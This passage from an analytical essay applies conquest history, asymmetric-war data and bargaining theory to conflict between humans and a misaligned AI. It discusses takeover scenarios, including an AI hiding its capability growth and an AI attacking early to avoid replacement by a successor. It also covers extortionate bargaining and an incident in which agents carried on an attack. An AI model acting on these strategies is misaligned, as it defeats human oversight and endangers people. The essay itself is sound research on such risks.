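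Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the place and its members fight among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. An AI might therefore be able to take over without fantastic technology if it surpassed its opponents by about as much as Cortés surpassed his.

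One objection is that Cortés had a great deal of help. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who resented Aztec rule. On those figures at least 98 per cent of his army was local, so we could reasonably describe the campaign as a rebellion with Spanish participation. Kokotajlo treats the allies as part of his case, because Cortés won them over through diplomacy. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise be a conflict between two groups of humans, in which one side's AI advisers end up in charge. This is plausible, but the AI's success would then depend on divisions among humans and on how badly some of them wanted its help.

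Luck and disease are harder to assess. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. After commenters pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, and found him because he expected a third case like the other two to exist. But other expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound from an attack by local people. A list of famous conquests is therefore good evidence that such conquests can happen, but much weaker evidence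 of how often they do.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas were plainly wars. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 with heavy losses, and Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. If an AI's advantage over humans were the same size as the conquistadors' advantage, the conflict would be a war, and humans might win it. The conquests are therefore a better guide to a conflict with the first dangerous AIs than to one with a superintelligence.

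### Why do weak sides sometimes win?

Weak sides win wars more often than you would expect from counting guns and soldiers. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was roughly ten or more times as strong as the other in population and armed forces. The stronger side won about seven in ten, but its share of wins fell steadily over time.

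| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1998 | 45.0% | 55.0% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to strategy. When both sides fought the same way, for instance with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about 76 per cent of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, as when guerrillas refused battle with a regular army, the weaker side won about 63 per cent of the time. He thinks weak sides did better in later periods because more of them learned to avoid the kind of fighting that suited their enemies.

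These figures come from a list of wars, which would not include a people who gave in without fighting or whom an invader slaughtered before they could organise. The list therefore leaves out many of the cases in which the gap in strength mattered most. A tenfold advantage is also much smaller than the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind between humans and AI. In Lanchester's equations, a side with ten times the numbers loses to one whose units are each 400 times as effective.

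The Australian political scientist Andrew Mack had offered a different explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), with Vietnam as his main example. The Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States, so defeat would not threaten its survival. They were fighting for their own survival and would accept far greater losses. They could win without destroying the American army if they kept the war going until enough Americans decided it wasn't worth fighting, and opponents at home could then press the government to leave.

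An AI could be on either side of this comparison. If humans could switch it off, it would have everything at stake, like the Vietnamese, and we shouldn't expect it to tire of the war. If humans couldn't seriously harm it, it might have as little at stake as the Americans did, and might give up a fight that was more trouble than it was worth. But the Americans could go home, while an AI that wanted the computers and energy that people controlled would have nowhere else to get them, at least at first.

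Political restraint looks even less likely to carry over. An AI would not answer to voters or soldiers' families. A group of AIs might disagree among themselves, but that might not stop them. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the agents questioned the attack and most carried on. Guerrillas can hide among civilians because an occupying army usually wants some civilians alive, to work or pay taxes, or is at least unwilling to kill everyone. An AI with no use for people and no scruples would not have to tell fighters from bystanders.

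Many of the weaker sides that won also had powerful allies. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam, and France helped the American colonists defeat Britain. Humanity as a whole could seek such help only from other AIs.

An AI might even use some of the weak side's best methods more effectively than the weak side can. Zweibelson describes how the Taliban spent years contacting members of the Afghan security forces by phone, text message and social media, and in person, to weaken their will to resist. In the summer of 2021 those forces collapsed much faster than Western advisers had expected. The Taliban had to work one conversation at a time, and Zweibelson asks what an AI could achieve if it could hold convincing conversations with millions of people at once.

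For these reasons, past victories by weaker sides give humans little reason for confidence, though Arreguín-Toft's finding about strategy may still apply. Humans would do badly in any contest that depended on outthinking a superintelligence, and would do better if they could force it into a different kind of contest.

### A war that people cannot follow

So far the weaker side has known roughly what kind of fight it was in, but some military writers doubt that this would last. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre uses "singularity" for the point at which AI has changed battle tactics so much that humans can't keep up. Governments could still start such a war and suffer from it, even if no officer could follow the fighting.

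In a 2023 article, Zweibelson describes a gradual loss of human control. At present a person usually approves what a weapon does, and in some systems only supervises it. Later, people may be unable to keep up with the machines, and finally a superintelligence may make every important decision on its own. In *War Becoming Phantasmal* (2024), he argues that this would transform war without ending it. Many earlier societies fought wars while believing that gods decided their battles. In his view, human control of war is a modern idea, and war could continue without it.

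Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, describes how an AI might wage such a "phantasmal war" by attacking a society's shared sense of what is real. It could flood social media with convincing fakes, crash financial markets and disable infrastructure without leaving any sign of who was responsible. The AI would not need to defeat an army in the field, because the soldiers would no longer see a reason to leave their barracks. People might lose without realising there had been a war. In one of his fictional scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwanese citizens suddenly stop wanting to resist China, and the only clue is that the rest tend not to use certain social media.

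He supports the label by citing Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist, who held that war is based on deception and that the best general wins without a battle. But Sun Tzu's general defeats an opponent who knows they are enemies and gives up because the position is hopeless. The Taiwanese in the scenario have not given up in this sense, since they don't know that anyone has done anything to them.

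Zweibelson's position also has an internal difficulty. He says war is a social construction, so what counts as war depends on what people believe it to be. If no human believed a war was taking place, it is hard to see what would make it one. He could answer that the AI might have its own idea of war, as he does suggest. But then the word would mean whatever the AI meant by it, and we would have no way of knowing whether its meaning resembled ours.

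A conflict with an AI could be a war even if people didn't understand the AI's moves, as long as they noticed them and kept resisting. Soldiers have often fought without understanding the enemy's weapons or plans. The Incas whom Pizarro ambushed had never faced gunfire, but they could see the enemy attacking them. If people noticed nothing, they would not resist, and the conflict would fail one of the five tests, the sustained exchange of moves.

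His most convincing example has AIs on both sides. In the story that opens the 2026 article, an American system takes control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030. A Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other without directly harming anyone. Nearly all advanced technology stops working, and people are left living as they did in the seventeenth century, unsure who won. Each system has aims, knows about the other and can harm it. If the destruction counts as large-scale violence, which is debatable, this is a war between two AIs, and the humans are civilians caught in it.

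## Why might humans and an AI of similar strength fight instead of making a deal?

If neither side could be sure of winning, both would have a lot to lose by fighting, so you might expect them to look for a deal. Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that we can't explain a war just by showing that each side expected to gain from it. War is destructive, so both sides would have done better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand, and we also need to explain what stopped them from doing so.

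Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

Goldstein applies this model to humans and AIs, using a version also found in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, in which war destroys a share d of the prize. A side with chance p of winning expects p(1 − d) from war. Suppose humans and an AI both want control of the world's computers and power stations, they are evenly matched, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each side expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, of the prize from war, so any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of it is better for both.

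The set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range. Its width is always d, because d is what they save by not fighting. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, so the AI would get a better deal but there would still be a deal to make. (Goldstein gives the far end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d). This must be a slip, since both ends would then be 0.4 in the evenly matched case.)

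The model assumes that neither side likes gambling. An AI might, for instance if its training had given it a goal it could achieve only by controlling everything. It would then prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half. Fearon compares leaders with such preferences to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, though he thinks Hitler may have been one. We have no similar record for AIs. Powell points out that even gamblers could draw lots for the prize and avoid the destruction of a war. A lottery could also settle who gets a prize that can't be divided, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

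Goldstein discusses three obstacles to a deal: the sides may disagree about who would win, the balance of power may be shifting, and they may have no shared idea of where to stop. He thinks all three would be worse between humans and AIs than they usually are between states.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose humans and the AI each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. Each side then demands at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Their demands add up to 1.12, but there is only 1 to share, so no deal is possible.

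Milder optimism would be less likely to prevent a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, some deal remains possible unless the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. If war would destroy half of it, even two sides certain of victory could settle for half each. Disagreement about strength is therefore most dangerous when the two sides expect war to destroy fairly little.

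Goldstein gives several reasons why each side's odds of winning would be hard to estimate. Developers measure AIs with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over data and networks, and there is little history of that kind of fighting to learn from. An AI would also have different strengths and weaknesses from any human enemy. Biological weapons, for example, don't work on software. Researchers can't reliably read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and AIs sometimes behave unexpectedly outside testing. They might also make decisions far faster than people can.

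Goldstein recognises that these are reasons for uncertainty, and that two sides can be equally uncertain without disagreeing. He therefore adds that AIs may weigh evidence differently from humans, and that humans may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as tools. Someone who thinks people can always switch an AI off will put the human chance of winning at 1 and see no need to negotiate.

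Fearon would not accept all of this as an explanation of war between rational opponents. He argues that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same odds, so a disagreement between them must come from information that only one of them has. Overconfidence is a failure of rationality, so it is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. But it may be a common failure, and Fearon himself suggests that leaders' limited ability to handle complexity may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

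His main example of how secrets can prevent a deal is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but it couldn't easily convince the Russians of its strength. They would have dismissed a simple announcement as a bluff, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. An AI that had found a security flaw in the software running a power grid would have the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but engineers would then fix it.

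A mediator might not be able to help, depending on what the two sides are hiding. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal models, shows that if both sides know the odds of winning but neither knows how much the other wants to avoid fighting, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to their strength, and both will accept. If they are hiding their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if a court could enforce the treaty. A strong side will hold out for a large share, so a weak side has a reason to pretend to be strong, and only the risk of war discourages it from doing so.

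Disagreement about strength is a better explanation for why wars start than for why they continue. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually understand each other's abilities and determination well. If ignorance were the only obstacle to a deal, they should then be able to make one. Learning might take longer in a war with an AI, because the AI could change during the fighting and make earlier lessons useless.

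### A strike before the balance shifts

Two sides can agree exactly about the odds and still fight if they expect the odds to change. A side starts a preventive war to stop its rival from becoming stronger. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish this from a preemptive war, in which a side attacks because it thinks its opponent is about to attack.

Suppose one prize of 1 is at stake this year and another next year, and a war this year would settle who gets both. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance next year, because the AI is improving. War again destroys a fifth of whatever the sides are fighting over.

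- If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.
- If they wait, the most that the AI can give them this year is the whole prize, 1. Next year they would expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from fighting, so the AI need not offer more than that. Waiting is worth at most 1.08.

Humans therefore strike first, although a deal could leave both sides better off. The AI expects only 0.3 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.48, from a war this year. If it gave humans all of this year's prize and could bind itself to leave them 0.2 next year, humans would get 1.2 in total and the AI 0.8. But next year the AI would be strong enough to offer 0.08 instead, and humans know this now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it.

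This kind of conflict can start even if neither side has misjudged anything and the AI isn't planning an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Humans might attack because they expect to live in the future on whatever the AI chooses to leave them, even if they don't expect it to kill them.

The result depends on my assumption that the AI makes the offers. If humans could make a final offer next year, the AI would accept 0.72, its expected value from fighting, and humans would keep 0.28. Waiting would then be worth 1.28 to humans, and there would be no war. But if there were a third year like the second, humans would fight even if they made all the offers, because fighting at once would be worth 1.68 to them and waiting only 1.56. Powell gives a general condition for a long contest between patient sides: the declining side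 attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If d is a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

Goldstein expects a large shift for three reasons. First, scaling laws link an AI model's accuracy to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. These laws have held over a wide range, so he expects further investment to produce more capable systems. Second, some abilities seem to be emergent, meaning that they appear suddenly as models grow. Third, AIs may help build better AIs, which may then improve the next ones even faster.

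The second reason is the most disputed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets no credit for a nearly right answer, steady improvement can look sudden. The first reason also has a gap, because researchers use scaling laws to forecast how accurately a model will predict text or other data, and Goldstein has already warned against inferring military strength from test scores. Still, years of rapid improvement would very likely change the odds in a war.

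Some historical evidence supports this. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist. But Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth was enough to cause the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thinks the fear mainly made them more willing to risk war.

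Sometimes a deal would shift the balance of power. Humans might want the AI to accept an off-switch, and the AI might want permission to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, since each concession would make one side stronger and better placed to demand the next. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, after which they returned and demanded more.

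Goldstein may be too pessimistic about compromise. Later work by Fearon, which Powell discusses, shows that rivals can trade away sources of power peacefully if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, war is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth. Humans could therefore let an AI gain computing power in small steps without giving either side a reason to fight. An off-switch is harder to hand over gradually. A long series of small, peaceful concessions might also still leave the AI with most of what it wanted.

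### Limits that both sides can recognise

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how bad a war would get more than why it would start. Most wars are limited in some way. The two sides may spare each other's cities, stay on their own side of a river or leave their worst weapons unused. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too.

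| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AI 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | Humans 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 0.4q, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice only if q is above 0.5. Both sides would be much better off in a limited war, but if each thinks the other will probably choose total war, both will choose it.

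The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies come to expect restraint from each other through focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. For example, most people pick 1 when asked to pick the same positive number without conferring. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because both sides can recognize it without negotiating, and so can the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling also thought it mattered whether a side could retaliate in kind when its opponent crossed a line.

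Many of the limits that human enemies observe in war would protect only the humans in a war with an AI. Any general-purpose AI might be able to join the fighting, so there might be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own. An AI would have no cities or farmland to lose, and a ban on biological weapons would not protect it. Some of its data centres might be inside human cities, so humans could find it difficult to attack the AI without killing their own people. Distance would not help much either. An army gets weaker as it moves away from home, which makes it easier for distant countries to leave each other alone, but software can act anywhere that has a connection.

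Fearon doubts that a stag hunt explains why states go to war, because the two sides could solve it by talking. Powell also finds the explanation weak, because it doesn't show why they would end up with the worse outcome when a better one was available. Both are writing about the start of a war, whereas Goldstein is writing about escalation. Even so, an AI could presumably talk to people and propose limits in plain language, so the two sides wouldn't have to rely on rivers and coastlines.

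But talking helps only if each side believes the other prefers restraint. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a small doubt can spread. Suppose there is a slight chance your opponent will attack no matter what you do. If you are very nervous, that may be enough to make you attack first. Your opponent knows you might be nervous, so attacking now looks safer to them too, and the fear can grow until two sides that both wanted peace are at war. People know little about what AIs want, which makes this doubt hard to remove.

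Humans and an AI may also have more common ground than Goldstein suggests. An AI would probably care about its power supply and its stored copies, so humans could offer to leave some of its backups alone if it left their water supply alone. Goldstein mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that rivals could publish price lists for the damage they did to each other. Each human city might be matched with a particular group of computers. This arrangement would be grim, but it would give both sides a reason to hold back.

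### Would the AIs need a state?

AIs could fight as guerrillas without a government of their own. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most of the casualties. AIs would already be working inside human countries, and he compares them to an ethnic group that has few rights and shares a country with a more powerful group. A revolt would be most likely to succeed in a country with weak institutions, and AIs that won there might then found a state.

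In many human civil wars, the balance of power shifts towards the government. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that offers rebels a generous settlement, but the rebels keep fighting because they expect the government to recover and break its word. In a conflict with AIs, the rebels would probably be the side getting stronger, so the government would be the one with a reason to fight early, perhaps as soon as it noticed AIs organising strikes.

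If such a war started, it might last a long time. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, while wars between states from 1816 to 1985 averaged about 15 months. AIs and humans would also depend on many of the same power lines and networks, so it would be hard for them to separate and leave each other alone.

### What might prevent a war?

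Goldstein's remedies mostly address the causes of conflict he identifies. To reduce disagreement about strength, he suggests better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AIs make decisions, and war games that include AIs. He would also like AIs to analyse evidence roughly as people do, so that both sides would estimate the odds similarly.

Better measurement would not stop a preventive war, though. In the two-year example, humans attack because they know that their chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.1. If they had wrongly expected it to stay at 0.7, they would have been content to wait. A government that learned from an accurate test that AIs would soon overtake it might decide that this was its last chance to win a war against them.

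To deal with shifting power, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AIs improve and stopping them from improving themselves. A modest limit could be enough in the example. If humans' chance next year were 0.15 instead of 0.1, waiting would be worth 1.12 to them, the same as fighting, and any higher chance would make peace the better choice. The AI would gain too, because it would get about 0.88 from peace and only 0.48 from war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength to keep the peace. But someone would have to check that the AI kept to the limit, and companies and governments that profited from better AIs would be tempted to help it cheat.

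Goldstein suggests creating shared limits by clearly separating civilian from military AIs, and perhaps by giving AIs physical bodies so that they would have something to lose. He also suggests giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that any war might be about a border instead of about everything. But this would give a possible enemy its own base, and if the base made the AIs much stronger, it could cause the shift in power that humans feared.

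Goldstein's last proposal is political participation. Scholars have long argued that democracies almost never fight each other, so he suggests that AIs could become citizens of existing democracies or have a democratic state of their own. The pattern might not hold for AIs, though. One common explanation is that voters don't want to die in wars, and an AI with backups might not share this worry. Elections would also need new rules, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, an AI could win by making more copies of itself.

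### Would contracts and property help?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to give AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which humanity and a misaligned AGI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have got by ignoring each other.

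Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like those many countries give to animals, would have little effect. In the game, humans would give something up by honoring such a right and get nothing in return, so an AI would have little reason to trust it in a crisis. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI might then write software for a company in exchange for computing time. Each trade would be small, so neither side would gain much by cheating, and whoever cheated would lose all later trades. Over many years, they argue, the benefits of trade would be far greater than anything either side could win in a war.

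Fearon gives a reason to doubt that repeated dealings would be enough to prevent a fight. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. An AI that could permanently disable humanity in a single attack would be in a similar position.

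Trade can still help if it makes a successful attack less attractive. Suppose an attacker would lose so much trade that victory was worth 2,500 points instead of 5,000. Peace is worth 3,000, so if the other side is going to leave you alone, you now do better by leaving it alone too. The game has become a stag hunt, in which peace is possible but depends on trust. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if you think the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

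Property rights would also let AIs save, invest and buy more computers. These rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but they could also make AIs stronger, and humans might worry about the future balance of power. Humans would have a commitment problem too, because a legislature that grants property rights can take them away, and an AI might reasonably doubt that its savings would be safe after an election.

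The two-player game also leaves out conflict among humans. Humanity does not make decisions as one body, and a government that signed a deal with an AI could not stop every other government or company from attacking that AI. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to rival countries and describes a significant risk that one country will attack a rival before the rival can build a superintelligence. In that case, the first war over AI would be between humans. AIs are also unlikely to act as a single player. Some might side with the people they worked for, and a government that expected this would have less reason to fear AIs as a group.

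### How long would this stage last?

A conflict between evenly matched humans and AIs could meet all five criteria for war. Both sides would have aims and know about each other, and both could do serious damage and respond to each other's attacks. But Goldstein's models stop applying once AIs are far stronger than humans, so it matters whether a fast-improving AI would remain about as strong as humans for any significant time.

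Even a very clever AI would need time to turn its ideas into equipment, so it could be roughly as powerful as humanity for a while. During that time, the bargaining model might fit it better than its intelligence would suggest.

How long the two sides remain similar in strength depends on how fast the AI grows stronger. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total strength, the human chance falls from about 91 per cent to 9 per cent as the AI goes from a tenth of humanity's strength to ten times it. The AI's relative strength has to grow a hundredfold for this to happen, which takes between six and seven doublings. If it doubled every year, this stage would last more than six years, long enough for several rounds of negotiation or a long war, but if it doubled every day, the stage would be over in a week.

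If the AI passed quickly through the period of similar strength, power would shift more between one round of bargaining and the next, so humans would have more reason to strike early. They would also have less time to notice the shift and organise an attack. The AI would usually want to wait. In the two-year example, it gets 0.92 if humans do nothing and 0.48 if they fight now. It would therefore have good reason to look weaker than it was, or at least to seem to have stopped improving, and humans might pass the point of equal strength without knowing it.

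Not every AI would have reason to wait. Companies regularly replace their models, and an AI that expected a successor with different goals might think it would soon lose its influence. AIs as a group would be getting stronger, but this one would be in the position of a declining power. It might try to seize control with a poor chance of success because it didn't expect a better one later. An early attempt like this, by an AI that humans could still fight, seems more likely to lead to an evenly matched war than a patient AI choosing to attack when the odds were even.

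## Would a far stronger AI attack, trade with or ignore humans?

If an AI became much stronger than humanity, there would still be deals that both sides preferred to war, but these deals might leave humans almost nothing. When the two sides were evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, both preferred any split that gave humans between 40 and 60 per cent. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the prize, the AI expects 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent of the prize, from war, and humans expect 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 per cent. Both sides then prefer a split that gives humans between about 1 and 2 per cent. As the AI's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent and the destruction approaches zero, this range shrinks to a single point, where the AI has everything.

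This calculation assumes that war would do equal damage to both sides, which makes humans' position look stronger than it is. If fighting did 0.01 of damage to the AI and 0.3 to humans, because many of them would die, humans' expected value from war would be negative. They would accept any deal, and the AI still wouldn't offer them more than 2 per cent.

Where a deal falls within the range depends partly on who can commit to a demand. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which is about AIs bargaining with each other, describes an AI that demands everything if it can prove the other side will eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Humans can't show an AI their source code, but an AI that was good at predicting people might know when they would give in, and could follow the same rule.

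Even a very strong AI would rather accept a surrender that required nothing of it than fight a war in which it stood to lose anything, so peace would remain possible. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) makes a case for AI rights much like Salib and Goldstein's. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that negotiation could amount to extortion. He argued that the terms would get worse as the AIs stood to lose less from war and humans had less to offer, until the AIs offered humans a painless death if they didn't resist, which both sides would still prefer to a war. Barnett replied that extortion probably wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He expects humans to get something like a comfortable retirement, though he admits that he hasn't fully defended this view.

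### Would self-interest restrain the AI?

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson asks how an AI would treat humans if it gave their welfare no weight. His AI wants to make paperclips and can either buy or steal the zinc it needs from humans. Thompson removes the humans' protections one at a time and argues that the AI would often still have reason not to take everything. He ranks the payoffs without giving numbers, but made-up numbers can illustrate the argument.

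In the first case, a government can still punish the AI for theft, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI might get 10 from unpunished theft, 1 from trade and −5 from punished theft. It will then trade if it expects theft to be punished. But humans will punish it only if doing so harms them less than the theft would, so they might let small thefts pass, as police forces ignore some petty crime.

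In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can take everything this year and get 10, but people will then start to leave, and it will get only 2 a year afterwards. Or it can skim off some of the zinc, leave people enough to make staying worthwhile, and get 6 every year. The choice depends on its discount factor, which is the value it now puts on receiving one unit next year. Skimming is at least as good if:

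discount factor × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

The left side is the discounted value of the output the AI would lose by stealing, and the right side is what it would gain immediately. The AI therefore skims if its discount factor is at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing only 28. The AI never chooses fair trade, which would earn it 1 a year.

In the third case, one AI rules everywhere and people have nowhere to go. Thompson relies on the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles among his victims does better by taxing them than by taking everything they have. People who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so taking everything again cuts the AI's income from 10 to 2, and the AI faces the same choice as before. It taxes people if it is patient, and Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be, because software has no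 natural lifespan. The AI might promise to cap its share so that people would produce more. Thompson also warns that if developers try to make AIs safer by making them short-sighted, a powerful one could become more predatory.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if these raised their output enough, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty. History gives this only limited support, because slave owners' self-interest did little to protect people who were cheap to replace. On many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, enslaved people died faster than children were born, and owners bought replacements from slave ships instead of improving conditions.

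In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because other AIs also have claims on them, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows his answer from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3. The AI will pay if it values zinc delivered later at least three-fifths as much as zinc delivered now. If it is less patient, it will ignore people, and they will remain at subsistence.

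This last result depends on a change in the ranking of the payoffs. In the second and third cases, robbing people who produce little is worth more to the AI than trading with them. In the last case, it is worth less than either trading with them or ignoring them. Thompson justifies the change by arguing that the AI would have better uses for the energy and attention that theft would take. But an AI strong enough to seize anything might also be able to force people to work, which would defeat the plan of producing only enough to live on.

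Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. The third condition may be easier to meet than he suggests, because patience also depends on how fast the AI can grow its resources, not just on how long it expects to live. An AI that could double its resources every year by investing them would want 2 units next year in return for giving up 1 now. Its discount factor would be 0.5, the borderline in the example, even if it expected to live forever. An AI whose resources grew faster would do better to take everything immediately.

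### Why could a peaceful deal leave humans worse off?

Thompson shows that an AI might leave people something, but this could be much less than they have today. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to ask when humans would be at least as well off as before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other.

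A deal can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides without meeting this standard. A shopkeeper would rather pay a gang protection money than have his shop burned down, and the gang would rather take the money than burn it, but the shopkeeper was better off before the gang arrived. Each party to a bargain can count only on what it would end up with if there were no deal, which is called its disagreement point. A strong opponent can push this below what the party had before they met. The AI could do this without violence by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

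Mohseni's model has four main quantities:

- **Independence (θ)** is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation. At 0 it depends on humans completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- **Alignment (α)** is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1.
- **The cost of conflict for humans (δ)** is the fraction of their earlier welfare that they would lose if bargaining failed.
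- **The cost of conflict for the AI (γ)** is the output that it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s measures how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1. If AI lets humans use resources ten times as productively, s is 10, and humans need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

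Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans, so α is 0, and humans can't hurt it, so γ is 0. If humans get a share x of the resources and cooperate, the AI's output is proportional to its own share, 1 − x. If it takes everything and works alone, its output is proportional to θ, so it will only accept deals that give humans less than 1 − θ. If θ is 0.8, it will give up anything below 0.2, and since humans need only 0.1, some deals benefit both sides. Once θ reaches 0.9, no such deal exists. At 0.95, humans can get at most 0.05, which leaves them with about 62 per cent of their earlier welfare.

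The limit of 0.9 also assumes that a tenth of the resources is enough to sustain human workers and the institutions they rely on. If sustaining them took three-tenths, trade could keep humans as well off as before only while θ was below 0.7. The AI's capability doesn't affect either limit, because doubling it would double what the AI produces both with and without human help.

Humans could do badly even if the AI depended on them completely. Suppose sustaining the workforce takes only 5 per cent of the resources, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would lose half their earlier welfare if the talks failed. The AI offers them 5 per cent of the resources, and they accept because this leaves them with 62 per cent of their earlier welfare rather than 50.

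Humans' ability to hurt the AI can make up for its independence, because it raises the most the AI will concede to 1 − θ + γ. When θ is 1, that limit is γ. In the example, humans would then have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output to secure the tenth of the resources they need. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist. The threat would also weaken as the AI grew. If humans could destroy 100 equally productive data centres, they would threaten a fifth of the output of an AI with 500 of them, but only a fiftieth of the output of one with 5,000.

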